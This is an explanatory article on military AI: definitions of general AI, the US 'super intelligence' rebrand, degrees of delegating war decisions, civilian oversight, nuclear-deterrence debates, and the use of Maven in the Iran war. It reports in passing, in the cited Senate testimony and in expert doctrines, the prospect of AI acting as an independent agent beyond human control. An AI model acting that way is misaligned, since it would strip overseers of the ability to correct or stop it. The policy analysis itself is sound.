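# Why militaries want general AI and why governments withhold strategic authority from it

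## General AI, strategic authority and civilian oversight: what the terms mean

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces for intelligence, planning, logistics and weapons. Most military AI systems do one job each. Defence ministries are now also interested in general AI, meaning a single system that could do most of the mental work people do, including that of a staff officer or an adviser to a head of government. They expect such a system to speed up command and perhaps shift the balance of power. Their governments still leave the largest decisions, such as whether to go to war or use nuclear weapons, to people.

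In public debate, people often confuse what a machine can do with what anyone has permitted it to decide. A very capable system can have no authority, and even a crude one can have a great deal if someone connects it to a weapon and leaves it unsupervised.

### General AI, narrow AI and autonomous weapons

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, written for the research organisation RAND, defines it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says it is commonly understood as AI that could automate most jobs that now require human thinking. This is arguably a harder test, because holding a job takes more than performing cognitive tasks when asked. Congress told the Department of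 Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to form a steering committee to plan for AGI, but did not define the term in the law.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more exact. It takes a well-educated adult as the standard and splits human cognition into ten abilities that psychologists already test, such as reasoning, working memory and vision. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5's scores were uneven, with full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, seven out of ten for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

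*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten scores because a high score in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, gives GPT-5 zero because the model scores zero on retaining new information. This matters for a military adviser because a crisis can run for weeks, and an adviser who retains nothing from Monday's briefing is not much use by Friday. Developers can make up for some of this by storing notes outside the model.

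*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to a different gap. A definition built on psychological tests leaves out autonomous agency. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether answering prompts well is enough, so on one reading a machine could score 100 without ever acting on its own initiative.

Narrow military AI covers one kind of task. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, carries a target recogniser that cannot read a treaty or draft an order. Its makers trained it on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), who discuss the missile in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate that those frames would make less than ten hours of film, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill a vehicle's crew.

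An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without human input at the time. It need not be general or even sophisticated. Israel's Harpy, a munition that homes in on radar stations, belongs to a family of such weapons that has existed for decades. Centaur, software from the German firm Helsing, is more sophisticated. It took full control of a Gripen-E fighter in a test of air combat against a piloted Gripen, while a human on board supervised, but it can only fly and fight. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* describes GenAI.mil as a platform that gives US service members access to commercial generative models. By contrast with Centaur, it can do a broad range of tasks but does not fire weapons.

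An argument about bias in a face-recognition tool may therefore not apply to a missile, and an argument about missiles may not apply to a chatbot that drafts plans. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should avoid the word "AI" in these debates where they can and name the system they mean.

### "Super intelligence" in American official texts

The US government has since done roughly the opposite. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, reports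 and policy documents.

Under section 3 of Donald Trump's order, "Super Intelligence" has the meaning that federal law already gave "artificial intelligence", until Congress or the president changes it. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text. This very wide definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set, so it arguably includes spam filters. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, relied on the same clause of the US Code.

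The armed forces followed quickly. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reported in October that the Navy had made the new term mandatory. In November the Department of Defense renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the office's programmes and contracts continued as before. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, citing Military.com, reported that Marine Corps guidance also leaves the rules on responsible use unchanged.

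Researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence overall. The order uses the word broadly enough to cover a spam filter. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. Members of Congress have kept something close to the older sense. A House bill introduced five days before the order would ban "artificial superintelligence", which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes as any AI that outdoes people in most areas of thinking, or that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power.

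A new legal definition may come. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the president's science adviser had until late November 2026 to propose one, that the order does not say whether the proposal will be made public, and that only Congress can change the statute. For now, the term "super intelligence" in an American order or strategy paper does not show what the system can do, so readers have to look for the system's name and task.

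### Levels of war, and who decides at the top

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as when a destroyer's captain decides whether to fire on an approaching drone. At the operational level, a commander arranges many engagements into a campaign, for instance by deciding which sea lanes the fleet will patrol this month and with which ships. Strategic decisions concern the purpose and limits of the war itself, such as whether to blockade a rival's ports.

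A tactical decision can have a strategic effect, meaning a change in the balance of power or the course of a war. If a warship's captain misreads a radar track and sinks a passenger ferry, the decision is tactical, but the sinking may have such an effect. Software used only for tactical decisions can therefore still draw a state into a conflict that no minister chose.

In the United States, the president makes strategic decisions as commander in chief and sends orders through the secretary of defense to the regional commanders. The Constitution gives Congress alone the power to declare war and to fund it. Presidents have nonetheless begun many operations without a declaration. They have also disputed the 1973 War Powers Resolution, which generally requires them to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves.

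The British prime minister and cabinet act under the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise in the monarch's name. Since 2003 governments have often sought a vote in the House of Commons before major combat, but no statute requires them to, and Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without one. In China the armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace, but in practice the party leadership decides.

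These arrangements differ considerably in how many people can say no, but in all of them the chain ends with an identifiable human.

### Strategic authority and four degrees of delegation

Strategic authority is the power to make binding decisions about war aims, starting or ending hostilities, escalation, or nuclear use. An adviser may have more influence than anyone else and still lack this authority, because someone else has to approve the advice.

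A government can hand over a decision by degrees. Suppose that during a crisis it is considering a naval blockade of a rival's main port. International law treats a blockade as an act of war, which is partly why the Kennedy administration called its 1962 cordon around Cuba a "quarantine". An AI system could take part in four ways:

1. The system informs. It combines satellite images, radar and ships' tracking signals, and reports which tankers are heading for the port and which warships have left it. Ministers work out the options and choose. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that Wood and colleagues describe, already merges data of this kind.
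2. The system recommends. It compares a blockade with inspections and with doing nothing, ranks the three, and proposes a start time. The head of government signs or refuses. Israel's Gospel does something similar much lower down, proposing buildings, bridges and tunnels as targets, and Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike.
3. The system acts unless vetoed. It will send the fleet its orders at six in the morning unless the head of government cancels them first. A jammed telephone line now has the same effect as consent.
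4. The system acts alone. The government has stated in advance the conditions under which a blockade may begin, a practice known as predelegation when it concerns the use of force. The system judges whether those conditions hold, imposes the blockade, tightens or lifts it, and decides whether to fire on a ship that tries to get through.

A system that acts unless vetoed already has strategic authority, because it can start a blockade, for example, without any human action. The veto keeps a person in charge only if that person is awake, understands what is about to happen and has time to stop it.

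The harder boundary is between recommending and acting unless vetoed. Formally, a recommendation has no effect until someone signs it. But delegation can be de facto as well as formal. It is formal when a rule grants the power to decide, and de facto when human approval no longer changes the outcome. A president who has four minutes to decide, no independent information about what is happening at sea, and staff who have never seen the system overruled has delegated de facto, even though the system still needs a signature. Wood and colleagues give reasons to expect some drift in that direction even with ordinary target recommendations. The way software frames a choice can predispose people to accept it, and so can automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

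A system's degree of autonomy can vary independently of the level of the decisions it is used for. A ship's close-in gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles without human approval, but nobody thinks it has strategic authority. In a blockade, the same software might only provide information to help the cabinet decide whether to begin, yet route the patrol boats entirely by itself. It is therefore more useful to ask which decisions a system makes without anyone's consent than to ask how autonomous it is.

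### Civilian oversight

Civilian oversight means that elected or appointed civilians, legislatures, auditors and courts direct and scrutinize the armed forces. Its tools differ mainly in when they apply.

Civilians can set rules beforehand. A legislature could, for example, forbid any blockade that the head of government has not personally signed. The executive also writes rules, such as Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy, is more routine. It orders a team inside the defence department to write standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

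They can also monitor the system during use, through hearings, inspections and access to records. In the blockade case, a committee would want to compare the system's recommendations with the orders that followed. If the two never differ over hundreds of decisions, either the software is superb or the humans have stopped deciding, and the committee would have good reason to find out which. Legislators can obtain such detail when they try. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that officials had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. Logs from a military command system would be far more secret than those export records.

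Civilians can also impose sanctions afterwards, through dismissal, a smaller budget, prosecution, a court judgment or defeat at the polls. Electoral defeat is already a real possibility over AI policy in general. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

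Penalties for officials work tolerably well after a procurement scandal but much less well for strategic decisions, because sacking a minister does not undo a war that a blockade has started. Oversight of strategic decisions therefore depends more on rules that civilians set in advance. China has civilian direction of the military without democratic oversight. The party controls the army closely, but no opposition can win an election and open an inquiry.

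### Where things stand in late 2026

The strongest general-purpose models can now write and run software, solve hard mathematical problems and carry out computer tasks that take a skilled person hours. They are more capable than GPT-5, so its 2025 score of 57 understates what the best models can do now. But UA.News, citing the trade publication Breaking Defense, reports that no system surpasses human intelligence overall.

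No public evidence shows that any state has given an AI system strategic authority. The decision-support tools and autonomous weapons that Wood and colleagues catalogue sort intelligence, propose targets, fly aircraft or steer munitions, but none of them decides whether to start a war. It is less clear how reassuring this is, because Wood and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy forced them to infer some of what armed forces do with AI, and a government that had delegated strategic authority only in practice would have no formal order that could leak.

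## Would general AI give one state a decisive military advantage?

Governments that refuse to let AI decide on war still want the most capable AI they can get. The most ambitious reason is the hope of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Including nuclear-armed rivals matters because a great power can already coerce many non-nuclear states without AI.

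The argument that general AI would bring such a lead has four premises:

1. One state reaches general AI, or something well beyond it, before anyone else.
2. It turns that lead into military capability before its rivals catch up.
3. The new capability defeats the forces that now deter attack, above all second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could answer it.
4. The state can use the result politically, by making rivals give up things they would otherwise fight for.

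All four premises have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 66% chance. At 50% each, that falls to about 6%. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

The argument also assumes that the winning state can control its own system. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), this assumption divides experts who expect one state to dominate from those who expect humanity to lose control.

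### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case that general AI could give one state a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays that Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He thought general AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of only months could be decisive, since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He thought the leading side's military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

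In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive advantage. They list possible ways to get one, including sensors that make the ocean "transparent", AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, and a missile shield that stops retaliation, but they do not forecast that AI will provide them.

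RAND's version reached Congress in March 2025, when Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He drew on a paper that he and Joel Predd had published the month before. General AI, he said, might:

- produce a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a large advantage
- shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it at scale
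- teach non-experts to build dangerous weapons
- act as an independent agent beyond human control
- make the world less stable while states and companies compete to build it.

The idea of a wonder weapon is a narrower version of the argument that general AI would give one state a decisive military advantage. Mitre wanted the government to look for possible pathways to such a weapon and to have a plan in case China got there first, though he did not predict that one would emerge.

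Some opponents of racing accept much of the argument. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that everyone could lose a race to general AI, but he also writes in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that whoever controls the first superintelligence may gain enough power to stop others from building their own.

### From a better model to a better weapon

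Cyber operations are the quickest route to such an advantage because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. A state with such a model could use copies of it to search a rival's networks for flaws, write code to exploit each flaw, hide that code, and trigger it all at once. If the attack also disabled the rival's cyber forces, the rival couldn't respond with a cyberattack of its own. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike", after the nuclear strategists' term for a first strike that destroys an enemy's whole arsenal.

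But a country without electricity may still have missiles. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons have no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed.

Automated weapons research is slower but could matter more. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of countering it. A defender that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop each $1 million missile can't keep up with its rival. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender can stop each new missile for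 a tenth of what the rival spent on it.

Pimpale's example cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, but he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only bring its price level with the missile's. His evidence for the tenfold cut is also thin. He looks at the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28–48% of spending and administration and sales another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and purchased parts. Pimpale argues that parts could get much cheaper too, since a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. That may be right, but nobody has yet tested this claim about supply chains at scale.

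Large autonomous forces are the other route to a decisive advantage. Goldstein and Salib report that Aschenbrenner thought superintelligent systems could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon accepts that AI might produce brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. But he argues that building the swarm would still take factories and thousands of small decisions, made by people with different goals and different information.

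### A lead of months and weapons that take years

Analysts usually measure the American lead over China by counting the months between an American model reaching a score on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it. Public estimates of this kind have mostly fallen between a few months and about a year. They are rough, because companies hold back some of their best models and a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that a navy can use the system. The chip licences that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chair released in November 2026 may help Chinese developers narrow the gap.

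Major weapons take far longer. The United States awarded the main development contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Space systems may not be quicker. The United States plans a constellation of radar satellites that might help find submarines, and Pimpale expects the first to launch in 2028.

Suppose the United States and China each need ten years to build a new system, and China starts nine months later because its models are nine months behind. The United States then has the system to itself for nine months. Even this overstates the advantage, because China only needs a way to counter the American system, which may be cheaper and quicker to build. China can also watch the American satellites being launched while it works.

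This reasoning fails in two cases. The first is software. An armed force that already collects huge amounts of satellite imagery could get much better at analysing it almost overnight. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in March 2026, on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that rivals might not notice.

A lead in AI could also grow. If AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's models improve faster than the follower's, and a lead of months becomes a very large gap in capability. Bengio notes that the leading companies are trying to build such systems. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. A very fast take-off, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, could create a dangerous period before rivals had time to respond.

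Software can improve quickly, so an early lead in general AI is plausible. Turning that lead into decisive hardware is less plausible, unless AI also speeds up construction and testing to a degree nobody has demonstrated. Most plans for defeating a nuclear deterrent need large numbers of satellites, interceptors and underwater sensors, and it is much harder to see how those could improve as quickly as software.

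### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

Suppose an attacker strikes a country with 200 nuclear warheads, about as many as Britain has, and destroys 95% of them. The ten that survive could destroy ten cities, even though a 95% success rate would be a triumph in almost any other kind of battle.

The attacker's problem looks worse when expressed as a probability. If each warhead has a 95% chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about one in 28,500. At 99% per warhead, the chance is only 13%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.97% per warhead.

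In practice, the chances of destroying each warhead are not independent, since many warheads share a submarine or a base. An attacker that finds one submarine can destroy many warheads at once, but missing one can ruin the whole plan, because a single submarine might, by Winter-Levy's figure, carry as many as 200.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for wakes on the surface. It could also direct underwater drones to follow whatever the sensors found. Pimpale also suggests using satellites with lasers that can detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres, though only in clear weather. He concedes that only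 underwater drones could track submarines consistently.

Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short ranges. Submarine operators can also counter the drones cheaply, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, likewise thinks the necessary sensors would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics, which better AI alone would not supply.

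Some history supports the other side. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. So nuclear forces can become vulnerable for a time. But Winter-Levy says that even then, the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

Missile launchers on trucks, which Russia and China both use, look more vulnerable, because AI is good at finding known types of vehicle in large numbers of satellite images. Even an approximate location would help an attacker, since a smaller search area takes fewer warheads to cover. But the attacker must still pass the location to a weapon and hit the launcher before it drives away, and Horowitz stresses that this takes time. The launcher's owner can also hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive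 faster. Lalwani points out that several of these defences are low-tech, so a state without good AI can still use them against an attacker that has it.

Missile defence could in principle intercept the warheads that a first strike missed. If each of the ten surviving warheads had an 80% chance of being intercepted, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about 11%. An 80% interception rate would be excellent by present standards. Interceptors have less than half an hour to pick out warheads travelling at around 20 times the speed of sound from among decoys that cost far less than interceptors do. A state whose missiles could no longer get through could also try to deliver a nuclear weapon another way, such as by torpedo or by smuggling a bomb across the border. Fearon thinks smugglers might move a bomb about as successfully as they move drugs.

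An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. AI could help hackers blind early-warning systems or delay messages, and a delay of even minutes would help if the rest of the attack were already under way. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, but also the hardest to assess. Yet some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government no longer exists. The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real networks, because a rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

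### How far the experts disagree

Most of the recent analysis favors the view that nuclear deterrence would survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach that view while allowing for a fast take-off, and Horowitz thinks it is unclear whether better surveillance will undermine second-strike forces at all. Fearon goes further, arguing that general AI is unlikely to change the central fact of the nuclear age, that each side can destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army.

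Fearon prefers to look for limits on what superintelligence could do, because believers in decisive advantage can otherwise answer any objection by saying it will invent something nobody has thought of. If one may assume any ability the laws of physics allow, he argues, there is nothing left to discuss and no defence worth planning. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no machine has the information to know the choice before the order goes out. Fearon also reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist of RAND, that combining all the sensor data for a perfect first strike is intractable for any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

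Pimpale thinks all this gives too little weight to cost. He argues that a disarming strike has mostly been too expensive rather than physically impossible, so a state that led in AI and could build cheaply would pursue radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors at the same time. He adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders more willing to consider a first strike. This is a serious argument, and a better one than an appeal to unknown inventions, but it depends on the uncertain cost savings described earlier. It also requires a rival to stay far behind in AI for years, even though it can see the projects being built.

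The other dispute concerns how much protection is enough. In her interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Luisa Rodriguez said that an attack with five weapons is extremely different from one with 300. In line with that view, the United States has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, even where it could not prevent it entirely. Many academic strategists reply that no sane leader would accept the loss of even a few cities, so destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal gives little advantage. More AI research cannot settle this dispute, because the answer depends on what a leader would risk, and for what.

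Believing that deterrence is failing could be dangerous even if it isn't. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate. The state might then disperse its weapons or let lower-ranking officers launch them, which would protect the deterrent but make an accident more likely.

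### Why invention is not enough

If one state gets general AI early, its armed forces still have to use it well, and historians of military technology have good reason to doubt that this follows automatically. Breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature technologies at the start of the American Civil War, but leading Union generals distrusted them and kept their soldiers on familiar muzzle-loaders. According to research that Horowitz cites, this delay probably hurt the army's performance. He concludes that technological leadership is "less than half the battle" in turning technology into military power. The winners are generally those who work out how to organise and fight with the new tools.

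Mitre, whose wonder weapon is often the starting point for talk of decisive advantage, similarly told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers also gain the most economic power from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the whole economy, which a country can do without having led in inventing it.

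To use general AI well, an armed force needs secure computers, usable data, trained officers and plans that allow for the system's errors. A country whose models are six months behind a rival's might well fight better if it is two years ahead in these other areas. A late adopter can also see which uses worked for others and copy them.

A decent reply to the adoption objection is that general AI might itself write the software, draft the doctrine and train the staff, removing the bottlenecks that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, such as repeating rifles in the Union Army. Horowitz's article does not really answer this, because it deliberately covers only AI built for specific tasks. Even on generous assumptions, though, militaries would still have to test the system and persuade commanders to rely on it. An AI can produce a new war plan in an afternoon, but finding out whether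 10,000 people can carry it out takes exercises that cannot be rushed.

### What a winner could do with it

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an official who said an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, and believe it firmly enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. Nobody could have tested the full attack beforehand. If the system had missed one submarine, a retaliatory strike would hit American cities.

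The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Winter-Levy takes this as evidence that norms and public opinion restrain even very powerful states. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because for most of that period the United States had at most a few dozen bombs and could not be confident of winning a war against the Soviet Union with them.

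North Korea is a better test of what wealth and conventional strength can achieve against a nuclear state. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, and Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea at about a thousand to one. The two countries still cannot make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, so AI-driven economic growth alone probably wouldn't enable a state to disarm a nuclear rival either.

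However, this evidence only covers a world in which second-strike forces survive. If AI removed them, history would offer little guidance. Pimpale argues, probably rightly, that the leading state would not have to fire anything, because a credible threat to win almost any war would give it enormous leverage. The political premise therefore depends heavily on the nuclear one, where the evidence for a decisive advantage is weakest.

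### The large but ordinary advantage

A lead in general AI would be decisive if it let a state force a nuclear-armed rival to give up things the rival would risk nuclear war to keep, such as its territory or its government. With a lesser advantage, even a very large one, the leading state could win only the disputes that its rival does not think worth that risk.

Nuclear weapons do not deter many conflicts. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over it would not have been credible. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with much better AI to win more conflicts of this kind, and perhaps to start more of them. Better intelligence analysis, cheaper drones and more capable cyber forces would all help, and none of them requires the ability to find an opponent's nuclear-armed submarines. Militaries could also adopt these improvements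 gradually, with some units using them well before others, as they have with earlier technologies.

A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally cannot threaten nuclear retaliation if it is attacked. An advantage from general AI that would not be decisive between the United States and China could therefore be overwhelming against such a country.

Defence ministries therefore have solid reasons to pursue general AI even if they don't expect it to produce a decisive weapon, but they have much less reason to believe that losing the race would mean subjugation. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost while deterrence held, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its ability to project force abroad. They think it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

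## AI in planning and command, and how advice can become authority

Armed forces expect most of the ordinary advantage of AI to come from faster work in headquarters. Officers call the aim "decision advantage", which means understanding a situation, deciding and acting faster or better than an opponent. Speed is much easier to measure than quality, because a command can count the targets it struck in a day but can rarely show that it chose the right ones.

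### How a headquarters reaches a decision

A military staff works in a cycle of gathering information, drafting courses of action (alternative plans for reaching the commander's aim), comparing them, and issuing orders for the one the commander picks. If the aim is to stop missile attacks on merchant ships, intelligence officers look for the launchers, and planners propose bombing them, jamming their radars or rerouting the ships. The staff compares these plans by cost, risk and time, and sends the chosen one to squadrons and ships as orders with routes and timings.

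Gathering information has usually taken most of the effort. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. One analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of one satellite company's pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

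AI can shorten every step. Image-recognition software picks out the pictures that contain vehicles, and language models summarise reports and draft plans. Other software can compare aircraft to find which would reach a target soonest with enough fuel. A planner can then send the order from the same screen instead of retyping it into another system.

A headquarters can use the time it saves to let its officers think longer about each decision or to have them make more decisions. In the American record so far, officers have mostly made more decisions.

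### Maven and the newer planning tools

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

The Maven Smart System, the project's best-known product, shows intelligence from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources into its version in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, and the user orders the strike and watches the result. A language model, which was Anthropic's Claude when the war with Iran began, lets officers ask questions in plain English and can suggest courses of action.

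CSIS reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The result is strong evidence of higher output per person but little evidence of accuracy. Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which cites Defense Department data. A user who accepted every identification would therefore make many mistakes.

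Maven has still spread quickly. In a memo of 9 March 2026, deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which DefenseScoop (2026) reported would give it steadier funding. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

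All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region or field, now use Maven. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it has replaced six to ten older systems, and that the Pentagon is adding data on supplies, budgets and force readiness, along with simulations for testing plans. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a separate project, Thunderforge, which is meant to give planners in the Indo-Pacific and European commands AI agents that help draft and test plans. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task without a person prompting each step.

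Agent Network goes further, at least in its stated aims. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 9 January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), which argues mostly from the need to outpace rivals. The project is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result, so the project covers the design of whole campaigns as well as single strikes. Hegseth required a first demonstration to users within six months. There is still no public measure of how well the agents plan.

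GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial language models, is the most general of these tools and the furthest from combat. Under Hegseth's strategy, it is meant for all three million military and civilian staff. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said up to two million people a week were using it, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used any AI before, according to MeriTalk. Stanley is responsible for the portal, and his figure doesn't show whether people were using it to plan operations or for routine work such as editing emails.

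### What is known about the war with Iran

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. According to Stanley, Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Military Times reports that Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop.

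These figures count strikes but don't show how many targets came from software rather than from lists that analysts had prepared over years. The comparisons with earlier wars are also loose. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, whereas Cooper, in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), called the effort nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two may be measuring different things, but the tenfold figure is too uncertain to treat as a finding.

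The war also exposed a planning problem. Stanley told one conference that the department needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions. He told another that it had underestimated how long wars last. In other words, American forces had become very good at choosing the next target before they could reliably plan for the weapons a long campaign would use, and without that planning a faster staff can have an advantage in every engagement and still run a war badly.

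On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guards base, and American databases still listed the site as military. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials described the findings to Bloomberg in September 2026. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

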